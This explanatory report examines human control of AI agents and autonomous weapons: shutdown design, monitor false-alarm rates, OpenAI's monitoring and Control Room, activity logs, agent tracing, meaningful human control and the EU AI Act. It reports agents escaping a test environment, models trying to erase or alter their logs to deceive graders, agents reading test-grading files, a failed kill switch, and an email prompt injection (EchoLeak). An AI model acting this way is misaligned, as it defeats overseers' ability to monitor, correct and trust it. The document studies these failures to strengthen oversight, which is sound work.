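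A system can be shut down safely only if it has a safe state to stop in. In the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), the engineer John McDermid separates systems that designers can make safe by switching them off from those that must keep running until they reach a state of minimum risk. A market belongs to the first group, because completed trades stand and the remaining orders can wait. In the second group, a car may need tens of seconds to pull over, a ship may need several days to reach port, and an aircraft in flight has to land first. McDermid considers this group the hardest to assure, because the system has to keep working safely after part of it has failed.

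Office software can fall into either group. An agent drafting a report can stop at any word. But an agent moving 10,000 customer records might delete each one from the old database before writing it to the new one, and a halt between the two steps would lose a record. If the agent writes and checks the new copy first, a halt leaves a harmless duplicate. Database software can also treat the two steps as a single operation that either finishes completely or has no effect. Designers can therefore create safe stopping points for many office tasks, but they have to do so before a halt is needed.

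Stopping an agent may not stop its work, because it may already have scheduled a payment for midnight or asked a second agent to finish the job. A full shutdown has to cancel the scheduled work, stop the other agents and withdraw the passwords they use. The company should also decide beforehand who may order a shutdown before anyone knows the cause of the problem, which Knight Capital had not done.

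Markets are also easier to halt than most AI agents because every order has to pass through an exchange or another trading venue, so a few organisations can stop trading in a share across the whole country. A company can build a similar checkpoint for its own agents, but agents from thousands of companies reach websites, banks and one another by many routes. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that periodic oversight, as under the EU's AI Act, does not give regulators suitable tools to intervene in what agents do. If agents from several companies trigger one another's actions in a loop, each company could halt its own agents but might see only its own part of the loop.

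## Automated monitors and activity records

A *monitor* is software that examines another system's behaviour and raises an alarm or triggers a response. An exchange can halt trading automatically because it can measure prices, but no single measurement can detect that an AI agent has misread its instructions or opened the wrong customer's files. The agent's owner therefore needs a monitor that can recognise harm from less direct signs.

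### How a monitor works

A law firm that uses agents to file documents might set up a monitor that works in three steps:

1. *It collects signals*, such as which folders each agent opens, which outside addresses it contacts and what it writes while planning its work.
2. *It compares them with a rule or a learned pattern.* A rule might forbid an agent that works for one client to open another client's folder. A learned pattern comes from software trained on past activity, which gives each action a score and flags any score above a threshold.
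3. *It alerts a person or triggers a response*, such as suspending the agent's account.

Staff can read a rule and predict what it will flag, but a rule covers only the dangers that someone thought of. A learned pattern may catch a new kind of mistake, though nobody can say in advance exactly which actions it will flag.

When a person can't respond in time, only an automatic response can help. But an automatic response also makes mistakes more harmful, because a false alarm interrupts useful work instead of just wasting the time of the person reading the alert.

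### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's agents take one million actions a day, and 10 of them are harmful. Its monitor catches 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

real alarms = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.001 = about 1,000

The company gets about 1,010 alarms a day, and fewer than 1 in 100 are real. Reviewing them at 3 minutes each takes about 50 hours. Because almost all the alarms are false, staff will probably start to dismiss them quickly, as people do with requests for approval.

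The monitor performs this badly because harmful actions are so rare. If 1,000 of the million actions were harmful, the same monitor would raise about 990 real alarms and 1,000 false ones, so about half of its alarms would be real. A buyer therefore cannot judge a monitor by its accuracy without also estimating how often agents cause harm.

The company could change the threshold. The other two rows in this table use invented but plausible figures:

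| Threshold | Harmful actions caught | Harmless actions flagged | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 99.9% | 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Original | 99% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| Higher | 90% | 0.01% | 100 | 8% |

With the lower threshold, the monitor would catch one more harmful action every 11 days but would also raise 9,000 more false alarms every day. With the higher threshold, staff could read every alarm properly, but the monitor would miss one harmful action a day instead of one every ten days.

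A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose a slower program examines only the 1,010 flagged actions, keeps 95% of the real alarms and dismisses 95% of the false ones. About 9 real alarms and 50 false ones remain, so one in six is real and staff need only three hours a day to review them. Together, the two checks miss about six harmful actions every ten days, including some that the first caught but the second wrongly dismissed.

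The company could instead run both programs on every action and respond when either raises an alarm. Together they would miss only one harmful action in 2,000 but raise about 51,000 false alarms a day.

### Checks with the same blind spot

These figures assume that the second check makes its mistakes independently of the first. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions, and their misses are unrelated, both miss only 1%:

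0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

Suppose both monitors read the same log, and 5% of harmful actions leave no trace in it. Neither monitor can catch those actions. If each still misses 10% overall, the two together miss about 5.3%, and a third monitor of the same kind lowers this only to about 5%. A monitor that reads something else, such as network traffic, could catch some of the actions that the log omits.

In its technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI similarly calls for several overlapping and independent controls for each security goal. Two AI reviewers built from the same model may not be independent, because they may misjudge the same actions.

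### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) about a month after the Hugging Face intrusion. The company said it now required monitoring of all training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the intrusion. For its Astra models, which were more capable, it required monitoring of all internal work with tools. It later extended this to customers' use of Astra with tools.

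OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) sets out a sequence of checks. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the first uses small detectors that read a model's internal activity. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible and accepts extra false alarms. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent messages, reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can write and run code to examine the evidence. Human responders handle the cases that may need intervention.

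Like the two-step example above, this runs the checks that need fewer resources first. OpenAI also sends the AI reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the first detectors did not flag, in case they missed something. Activity from its most advanced training runs and its staff's coding agents goes straight to the reviewer.

OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If staff cannot "conclusively determine" within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

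The pause rule may matter more than the deadlines. Staff had let the security test continue after the 27 June alert. Under the new rule, uncertainty is a reason to pause, and staff need evidence to let the test continue. In August, OpenAI was also developing a way to shut down tests automatically if the people it paged did not respond within a short period.

In November, OpenAI announced *Control Room*, a central system for stopping models. It ends a model's output at most 35 seconds after a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each research job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. Control Room stops a job by refusing its further requests. The delay arises because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking every request. OpenAI says it is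 working to reduce the delay to zero.

A monitor can order a stop without waiting for a person, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. If Control Room, OpenAI's system for stopping models, breaks down, it blocks all requests until it works again. An outage therefore interrupts harmless research, but a fault or an attack cannot leave the models running without a way to stop them. When OpenAI announced the system, this protection covered research on the most advanced models, and the company planned to extend it to other research within days.

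The table adds up the stated times, assuming that each step takes as long as OpenAI's limit or target allows. It uses the average rate of the July intrusion, 163 actions an hour.

| Step | Longest stated time | Actions in that time |
|---|---|---|
| The AI reviewer checks recent activity | 30 minutes (target) | About 82 |
| The system notifies staff | 30 minutes (target) | About 82 |
| Staff decide whether to pause | 30 minutes | About 82 |
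| Control Room stops the model | 35 seconds | 1 or 2 |

The steps take about an hour and a half in total, enough time for almost 250 actions. An automatic stop could skip the two middle steps and save an hour. Either process would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took two days to reach Hugging Face's production systems, but both would be too slow for a failure like Knight Capital's, which cost about $6 million every 35 seconds.

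Real responses can be faster than these limits. In September, a person began reviewing an alert 18 minutes after a model reached the internet. OpenAI also replayed the recorded July activity through its new system, which, according to Business Today, raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what had happened when it built the system, so a new kind of incident would be a harder test.

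A stop command also has to work when someone uses it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed in the September incident, about seven weeks before the company announced Control Room. Even when such a switch works, it only prevents the model from producing more output and may not stop programs the agent has already started.

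OpenAI relies mainly on training its models to behave well and describes monitoring as an additional layer of protection. Its *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that monitoring a model's written reasoning was less dependable with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes evidence of what an agent actually did more important.

### What an activity log should contain

An *activity log* is a time-stamped record of a system's inputs, outputs and actions. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what investigators would need from one:

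- the developer's standing instructions and the user's request;
- outside information that the agent received, such as web pages and emails;
- the model's written reasoning, answers and actions;
- the inputs and outputs of the other software around the model, such as filters;
- the time of each event, and identifiers for the user, the session and the version of the model.

They also want developers to record changes to each version of a model, and the state of the agent's tools before, during and after use. If an agent bought the wrong goods, for example, the record of the shopping basket would show whether the agent added them or they were already there.

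Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need for full logs with EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the problem, but the public information does not show why the assistant complied. It may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's request, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. These failures require different fixes, and an investigator would need the full log to determine which one occurred.

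Logs also help people reverse mistakes, if they store the right details. A shop can discover from a log that an agent wrongly changed 300 prices, and if the log includes each old price, staff can restore them all in minutes. They can then study how the error began and change the agent's instructions or permissions. But a log cannot prevent the initial harm, such as sales already made at the wrong prices.

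### What an agent's own log leaves out

Most agents keep a log of their own steps, but the log can omit much of what happens during a step. When an agent runs a program, the log may record only the command and the text the program returned, not the files it opened or the computers it contacted.

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that observes an agent from outside. The tool runs the agent in an isolated virtual computer and records *system calls*, the requests that programs make to the operating system when they open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Because every program has to make these requests, the record covers both the agent and its helper programs.

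In one test, an agent had to find invented references in a bibliography. Its log recorded one action, running code to look up seven titles. AgentSpy recorded that the code connected 35 times to Crossref, an index of academic publications. These lookups were harmless, but the agent's log would be just as brief if the code had sent private files to a stranger.

Bühler and colleagues used these records to study work that appeared successful. Three models attempted 77 tasks three times each. In 88 combinations of a model and a task, all three attempts passed the task's automatic tests. Two researchers then inspected the records for those 88 combinations:

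- In 16, the agent had done something unrelated to the task in at least one attempt, most often by contacting an online service that the task did not call for.
- In 15, it had reached the result in at least one attempt without properly using the guidance supplied with the task.

In six of the 16, all with the same model, the agent had read the files that the tests used to grade it. The test results alone would not have revealed any of this.

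They also tested whether AgentSpy could detect harmful behaviour. They planted harmful instructions in the guidance for five tasks, using a different kind of attack in each, and ran each task five times with the instructions and five times without. The agent carried out the harmful behaviour in 18 runs. AgentSpy's rules detected 14 of these and raised no alarm in the other 32 runs.

In all four missed attacks, a program changed a setting inside the folder where the agent had permission to work, and the change would have caused harm only later. None of AgentSpy's general rules covered this, so applying them again would not have helped, but a new rule about that setting could have.

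There were no false alarms in the 32 harmless runs, but with so few runs, the true rate could be as high as about 9%. Showing with reasonable confidence that it is below 0.1% would require about 3,000 harmless runs without a false alarm. The researchers also found no significant slowdown from the recording, but the agents' working times varied so much from run to run that only a large slowdown would have been detectable.

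A system-level record shows what a program did but not why. It also covers only the virtual computer, so it misses anything the agent causes elsewhere. An investigator therefore also needs the agent's own log to see what the agent was trying to do.

The owner should store both records where the agent cannot change them. OpenAI found that the models involved in the July incident had sometimes tried to erase or alter their logs during training and tests, apparently to deceive the software that graded them. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors used.

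### Tracing an agent to its account holder

A website's owner may have a complete record of an agent's visits and still not know whose agent it was. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Owns This Agent?* that the information needed is split between two organisations. The website's owner can see what the agent does on the site, while the company that supplies the agent's AI model can see which account is using the model but not what the agent does elsewhere.

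They propose a way to connect the two, which would work like this if an agent were flooding a shop with false complaints:

1. The shop reports the problem to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. That body arranges for the shop's next reply to include a unique reference code.
3. The agent passes the reply to its AI model to decide what to do next, so the code enters the model supplier's log, next to the customer's account.
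4. The authorised body gives the supplier the code and the few minutes in which the agent read it.
5. The supplier searches that part of its log, finds the account, and can warn its holder or suspend it.

A short search period keeps the work manageable. If a supplier handled a billion requests a day, a ten-minute period would contain about seven million.

An owner who wants to stay hidden could remove or reword anything that looks like a code. Chocron and colleagues would then rely on features of the content that the agent needs for its task, such as the combination of topic and tone in a phone call. If the owner disguises those features, the agent can no longer do its job properly. Chocron and colleagues report near-perfect detection with codes when the owner is not trying to hide, and say that the content-based method withstands attempts at disguise.

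The proposal does not cover agents whose models run on the owner's computers, and it fails if the supplier has kept no log. The authorised body also has to know which supplier to ask, or ask several. The agent must still be active to read the code. In the Canadian library case, the government heard of the attempts more than three months after the last one, when it was probably too late to plant a code. A successful search identifies an account, which may be stolen.

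### Privacy, storage and cost

A log detailed enough for investigators to explain an incident also contains a lot of information about people who did nothing wrong. If an agent answers a clinic's email, its log will contain patients' symptoms, and an intruder who steals the log gets all of them. Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports include only redacted logs, while developers keep the complete versions for investigators who need them. The clinic could also record that an agent opened a patient's file but leave the file's contents out of the log. Investigators could then detect improper access, though they would not always have enough information to explain it.

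Tracing raises a similar concern, because a supplier has to search the activity of many innocent customers to find one account. Chocron and colleagues propose accepting requests only from authorised bodies with a legitimate reason, limiting how many requests these bodies can make, and recording each one.

Storage costs depend mostly on what the owner keeps. The company with 200 agents that each take 30 actions an hour would record 144,000 actions a day if they ran around the clock. If each record included a one-megabyte screenshot, the log would grow by about 53 terabytes a year. Text records of 10 kilobytes each would add about half a terabyte a year. The company might keep the text for a year and the screenshots for a month.

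Deleting records early saves money and protects privacy, but can destroy evidence of a breach discovered later. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. The researchers recommend a similar default, with longer periods for agents that handle money or do other risky work. Some customers have agreements under which a developer stores nothing by default, which protects their secrets but may leave an investigator with little to examine.

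Monitoring costs more to run than text storage. OpenAI estimates that its monitors use roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity they examine, although the figure varies widely between tasks. A company could save money by monitoring only its riskiest agents, but it would have to judge the risk correctly in advance. OpenAI's earlier monitoring focused on the work the company considered most dangerous and did not cover the July tests.

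### Who checks the monitor

A day without alarms may mean that the agents did nothing harmful, or that the monitor missed something harmful. Random checks of unflagged actions would rarely show which is true. In the example with one million actions a day, staff who checked 5% of the unflagged actions, or about 50,000 a day, would find a missed harmful action about once every 200 days.

Planting known examples is quicker. If the company staged 1,000 harmless imitations of harmful actions and the monitor missed 10, the monitor's miss rate for actions of that kind would be about 1%. But staff can only imitate harm they have thought of, so the miss rate for real harmful actions may be higher.

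OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current activity, and has people try to defeat the system. But when it described an earlier system for monitoring its own coding agents, OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how much that system missed in real work, according to SecurityBrief.

OpenAI runs the agents, the monitors and most of these tests, and decides which results to publish. Ezell and colleagues observe that developers have little incentive to share some of what they learn from incidents, and that outsiders cannot hold developers to account if the evidence stays inside the company. They therefore want developers to give investigators complete logs on request and, after serious incidents, secure access to the system itself. An outside investigator could then rerun the same version of the agent to test the developer's explanation.

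## Whether control exercised in advance counts as human control

Limits, halts and monitors all depend on decisions people made before the event. Suppose a commander protects a military base with a system that shoots down small drones. Its radar identifies each drone about four seconds before it reaches the fence, which is too late for anyone to check the target and approve a shot. The commander therefore decides in the afternoon what the system may shoot down that night. If it shoots down the wrong aircraft at 3 am, while the commander is asleep, people could reasonably disagree about whether anyone controlled that shot.

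### What meaningful human control means

Debates about such weapons usually focus on *meaningful human control*. Liu and Xu trace the term to a 2013 report by Article 36, a campaign group. The principle is that humans, not computers, should ultimately control decisions about lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. They add that no definition is universally accepted and that the term is not yet part of international humanitarian law. Supporters of meaningful human control want to prevent a *responsibility gap*. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines this as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

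The most influential account, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), gives two necessary conditions for such control.

*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them, and that it would have acted differently if those facts had been different. They describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave the right answers, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have called a husky in snow a wolf. A drone defence that classed drones as hostile because they flew at night would have the same fault.

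*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects. The same person has to meet both parts. Suppose the base system's programmers know that it confuses large birds with drones, but assume that the commander will allow for this. The commander accepts responsibility but does not know about the problem. Nobody meets both parts of the condition, so there is a responsibility gap.

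Neither condition requires a person to be present when the system acts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare the tracing condition to how people judge a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car when it crashes but is responsible for choosing to drink before driving.

Roorda argues that commanders keep enough control over an autonomous weapon if they follow NATO's existing procedures for choosing targets before they deploy it. Asaro insists that a person must make a decision close to the time of each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can be exercised from a distance and in advance, but doubt that existing procedures are enough. A commander would have to judge, for example, whether the weapon can obey the law in a particular place and whether an enemy could tamper with its software. Many commanders may lack the training to do so.

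Under their account, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack could meet both conditions. Showing that someone controlled an action in advance therefore does not show that the action was permissible.

In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) reports that engineers also complain that the concept gives them too little guidance. He describes a more practical scheme by Amoroso and Tamburrini, who distinguish three policies. Under *boxed autonomy*, which the sleeping commander has chosen, people confine the weapon to set limits beforehand. Under *supervised autonomy*, they watch it and intervene when necessary, and under *denied autonomy*, a person controls every critical event. Rules about the mission, the place and how the weapon works would determine which policy applies.

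### Devitt's argument for advance control directives

The fullest defence of control in advance comes from Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*. She proposes that commanders write an *advance control directive*, a document that authorises an autonomous system to act within set limits during a period when people cannot intervene. The idea comes from medicine, where people use advance care directives to accept or refuse treatments in case they later become unable to decide. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

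1. People cannot speed up careful moral deliberation to keep pace with a fast event.
2. They can deliberate before the event instead.
3. Medical directives show that an earlier decision can carry authority over later actions.
4. Commanders who deliberate properly and sign a directive can therefore answer for actions that are too fast to supervise.

Devitt claims that if the use of an autonomous weapon is justified in a particular case, it ought to have a directive that sets out why and makes someone accountable. She does not claim that autonomous weapons are justified.

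The directive would come at the end of a long planning process. The commander would work with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts and people with experience of similar operations. They would record what the system can do, the conditions it needs, the missions it may carry out and the risks the commander accepts. They would also record who is responsible for each function and what the system must log.

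Devitt wants commanders to rehearse fast events in slowed-down simulations. If the base system makes 12 decisions in 0.6 seconds, a simulation running 1,000 times slower would last ten minutes and give the commander 50 seconds to examine each decision. The commander might discover that the system chose its target before checking for friendly aircraft.

Slow events are also hard to oversee, because people stop paying attention. An underwater vehicle might survey the seabed for 30 days and meet another vessel only twice. A simulation running 720 times faster would fit the voyage into an hour. For a swarm of vehicles, Devitt suggests quickly running many simulations and showing people how the results vary.

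### Deliberating before the event

The first premise is partly true. Devitt accepts that training can speed up rule-of-thumb responses, such as a pilot's practised reaction to a threat. She also cites research in which people trained to handle uncertain information later made decisions faster. But no training would let someone weigh the risk to nearby civilians in a quarter of a second. The argument needs only the weaker claim that deliberation takes longer than some events last. The argument therefore does not support replacing supervision with a directive when an event lasts ten minutes and a person could think it through.

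The second premise depends on how well the rehearsal matches the real event. Boeing left the false sensor reading out of its simulator test for the 737 MAX, and a commander could make a similar mistake by rehearsing only with clear radar pictures. Devitt describes a wargaming tool that addresses this by delaying messages, corrupting data and making sensors less accurate. Such a tool can show how a fault would affect the system, but only if its users think to include that fault.

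### Deciding for other people

The medical comparison is weaker when the decision affects other people. A patient's refusal of a feeding tube has authority largely because it concerns the patient's own body, but a farmer who lives beside the base has not agreed to let wreckage fall on his house.

Devitt considers a related objection, that commanders do not risk their own lives when they sign a directive and so may take it less seriously than a patient would. She replies that they risk legal liability and moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something wrong. These risks give commanders a reason to be careful, but they do not mean that the farmer has consented.

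The commander's authority to endanger others must come from the law of war and the chain of command, as it would for an order given on the spot. The comparison with medicine supports only the narrower point that a decision can direct later actions when the person who made it can no longer take part. That may be all Devitt needs, since she leaves the design of the legal document to lawyers.

### Foreseeing enough

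Devitt admits that medical directives often fail. There is a lot of evidence that they don't lead to the outcomes that matter to patients, because illness changes quickly and few conversations cover what eventually happens. She warns militaries to take this seriously, since war is at least as unpredictable. She also cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed plan nearly led to disaster for the British.

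The number of possible situations doubles with each yes-or-no condition added. If the right decision at the base depends on ten such conditions, such as whether it is raining and whether friendly aircraft are nearby, there are 1,024 combinations. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take 171 hours, or more than four working weeks. With 20 conditions, the review would take about 20 years without a break.

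Devitt would authorise only the functions that people can plan for. The commander could limit the system to small drones over an empty firing range, and forbid it to fire in any combination of conditions that the team has not reviewed. Most of the million combinations would then need no review. But the system would let some hostile drones through, and Devitt holds commanders responsible for what their systems fail to do as well as for what they do. In her example, an uncrewed vessel on a secret mission comes across a stranded ship with citizens aboard, and could help only by revealing its position. The vessel will not stop to help if nobody considered that case beforehand.

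### When circumstances change

Suppose that on Monday the commander signs a directive that lets the system fire at any unidentified small drone over the range. On Wednesday, a hospital starts sending blood by drone across it. The system would follow the directive exactly and shoot down the drones carrying the blood.

In medicine, patients who are still able to decide can change their minds, and a doctor at the bedside can ask whether an old directive fits the present illness. Devitt points out that an autonomous system cannot change its mind or depart from what people have authorised. This makes it more predictable, but it also means that nobody is there to ask whether the directive still fits. The commander would not have signed the directive knowing about the hospital, so its moral authority has lapsed, yet the system goes on acting on it.

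The commander can reduce this risk by signing each directive as late as possible. A commander who signed an hour before nightfall would take account of the hospital's flights, and the directive would come closer to the decision Asaro demands. The directive could also list the facts it relies on, such as "no civilian drones use this route", and name an officer who must suspend the system if one of them changes. Devitt's systems would compare what their sensors detect with the information in the directive, but this helps only if a sensor can detect the change, and a camera cannot read a hospital's flight schedule.

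The argument is therefore strongest when the task is narrow and brief, and the commander had good information and could withdraw permission. It is much weaker for a weapon that searches a city for a month.

### The moral crumple zone

A signature can also make someone answer for a failure they had little power to prevent. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

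One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in the affected tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank. Because that tank was full, they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had skimped on testing valves and had ignored earlier trouble with the filters that clogged and started the accident. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed human error in a front-page headline.

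Rules can produce this result. Elish explains that US certification standards treat an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the pilot is the only part of the system left to blame. Yet designers can often predict such failures. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object.

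Elish also discusses the Tempe crash, after which the local police chief said within days that Uber would probably not be at fault. Elish's concept fits this case only in part, because an attentive operator would probably have had time to act. The actual operator was at fault, but so were Uber's managers. Elish's definition covers people with limited control as well as those with none, so the question is often how much of the blame the operator deserves.

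Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses while its screen showed that it had delivered no dose. The public learned of the accidents almost two years after the first one, when investigators had already blamed the manufacturer. Elish suggests that operators are more likely to become scapegoats when an accident is widely reported immediately.

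A commander who signs a directive could be in the same position as the operators at Three Mile Island. If the manufacturer hid the system's tendency to confuse birds with drones, the signature would make the commander easy to blame. On Devitt's account, commanders who received only partial information did not decide freely and so cannot be fully responsible. Devitt's directives would also separate the functions the manufacturer designed from the actions the commander authorised. That would help an investigator, but only if the manufacturer had disclosed what it knew.

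### The Red Cross and US military positions

The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a stricter view than Devitt. She reports that its 2021 position calls for effective human supervision of autonomous weapons, with timely intervention and deactivation, and for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The committee considers the effects of autonomous weapons hard to predict and limit, and sees humanitarian, legal and ethical dangers in the loss of human judgment.

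Four seconds is too short for anyone to meet the demand for timely intervention by stopping a single shot at the base, but an officer on duty could switch the system off after its first mistake and prevent a second. The Red Cross position is therefore a good reason to keep someone awake even when the commander has signed a careful directive. The Red Cross's proposed ban does not depend on reaction times, so faster supervisors or better directives would not address it.

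The US military sets a looser standard. According to a summary by the Department of Defense, its Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires evidence that a weapon performs well under realistic conditions. It does not require a person to approve each shot. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention after someone activates it. When the Pentagon last revised the text, an official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive did not prohibit developing any particular weapon system.

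An advance directive could meet this standard fairly easily, because people can exercise judgment before they activate a weapon. The standard's weakness is that "appropriate" leaves open how much judgment is enough, so a commander who only skimmed a form could claim to have met it, just like one who rehearsed for a week.

The directive's wording may soon change. The January 2023 version was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that the White House has since ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. Congress may also put the standard into law. A defence bill that a Senate committee finished drafting in June 2026 repeats the phrase about human judgment and adds "ultimate human responsibility", according to the Arms Control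 Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill does not specify what human judgment would look like.

Other governments disagree on the wording too. In September 2025, 42 states jointly called for "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Australia was not among them. NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and a British military policy refers to "appropriate human oversight".

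### Refusing to use agents that people cannot follow

Some critics would avoid the problem by not using such systems. A 2026 commentary on Mondaq, a website for professional advice, argues that the most advanced AI agents are too fast, opaque and interconnected for people to understand what they are doing and then act. It recommends starting with simple office tasks.

This is a sensible default when the agent offers only convenience. A company that cannot follow its payment agent can go back to paying invoices more slowly. The default is harder to justify when refusing to use the agent also causes harm, as it would if the base had no other defence against drones. Few people would want to remove automatic emergency braking from cars, even though it also acts too fast for the driver to follow.

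The commentary would still allow complex, high-stakes agents if the business case is compelling and the team is very experienced, and it predicts that automated monitors will give people back some control. Relying on the business case is troubling because the company gets the profit while its customers may bear the harm. A stricter test would require that the people at risk also stand to benefit.

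### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not settle the question for military systems. It sets duties for civilian systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants.

Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

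- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system after its release. Other articles require companies to keep the logs for at least six months in most cases, which is long enough to cover a delay like the one in the Medicare portal case.

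Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. Articles 12 and 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that form part of products that other EU laws already regulate, such as lifts and medical devices.

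Advance limits alone would probably not satisfy Article 14, because it requires that people be able to oversee the system while it is in use. But it does not require them to approve every action, and it lets developers build some of the oversight into the product before they sell it. Limits could therefore be part of a lawful arrangement that also includes a monitor, a stop procedure and a trained person. No court has tested this reading, because the duty is not yet in force.

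Suppose an employer uses an agent to screen 2,000 job applications overnight, and limits it in advance to rejecting people who lack a licence the job legally requires. If the agent sent the rejections at once, the recruiter would discover a misread licence only after the applicant had received the rejection. If the agent held them until noon, the recruiter could check a sample, reverse mistakes and stop the agent before anyone lost a chance at the job. The second design has a much better claim to meet Article 14, although the agent works equally fast in both.

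A stop button may satisfy one provision of Article 14 and still give people little influence. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use the term "trivial monitoring" for an arrangement in which a person can end the process but cannot otherwise affect its result. They distinguish this from arrangements in which a person makes a single choice at the end or contributes repeatedly along the way. They argue that Article 14 only partly accounts for these differences, and that the law should assign responsibility according to the arrangement people actually work under. Under their definitions, a system that never consults anyone and that nobody can interrupt has no human in the loop, however carefully someone set its limits beforehand. They also warn that involving people more closely makes it harder to establish whether the person or the software was responsible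 for the result.
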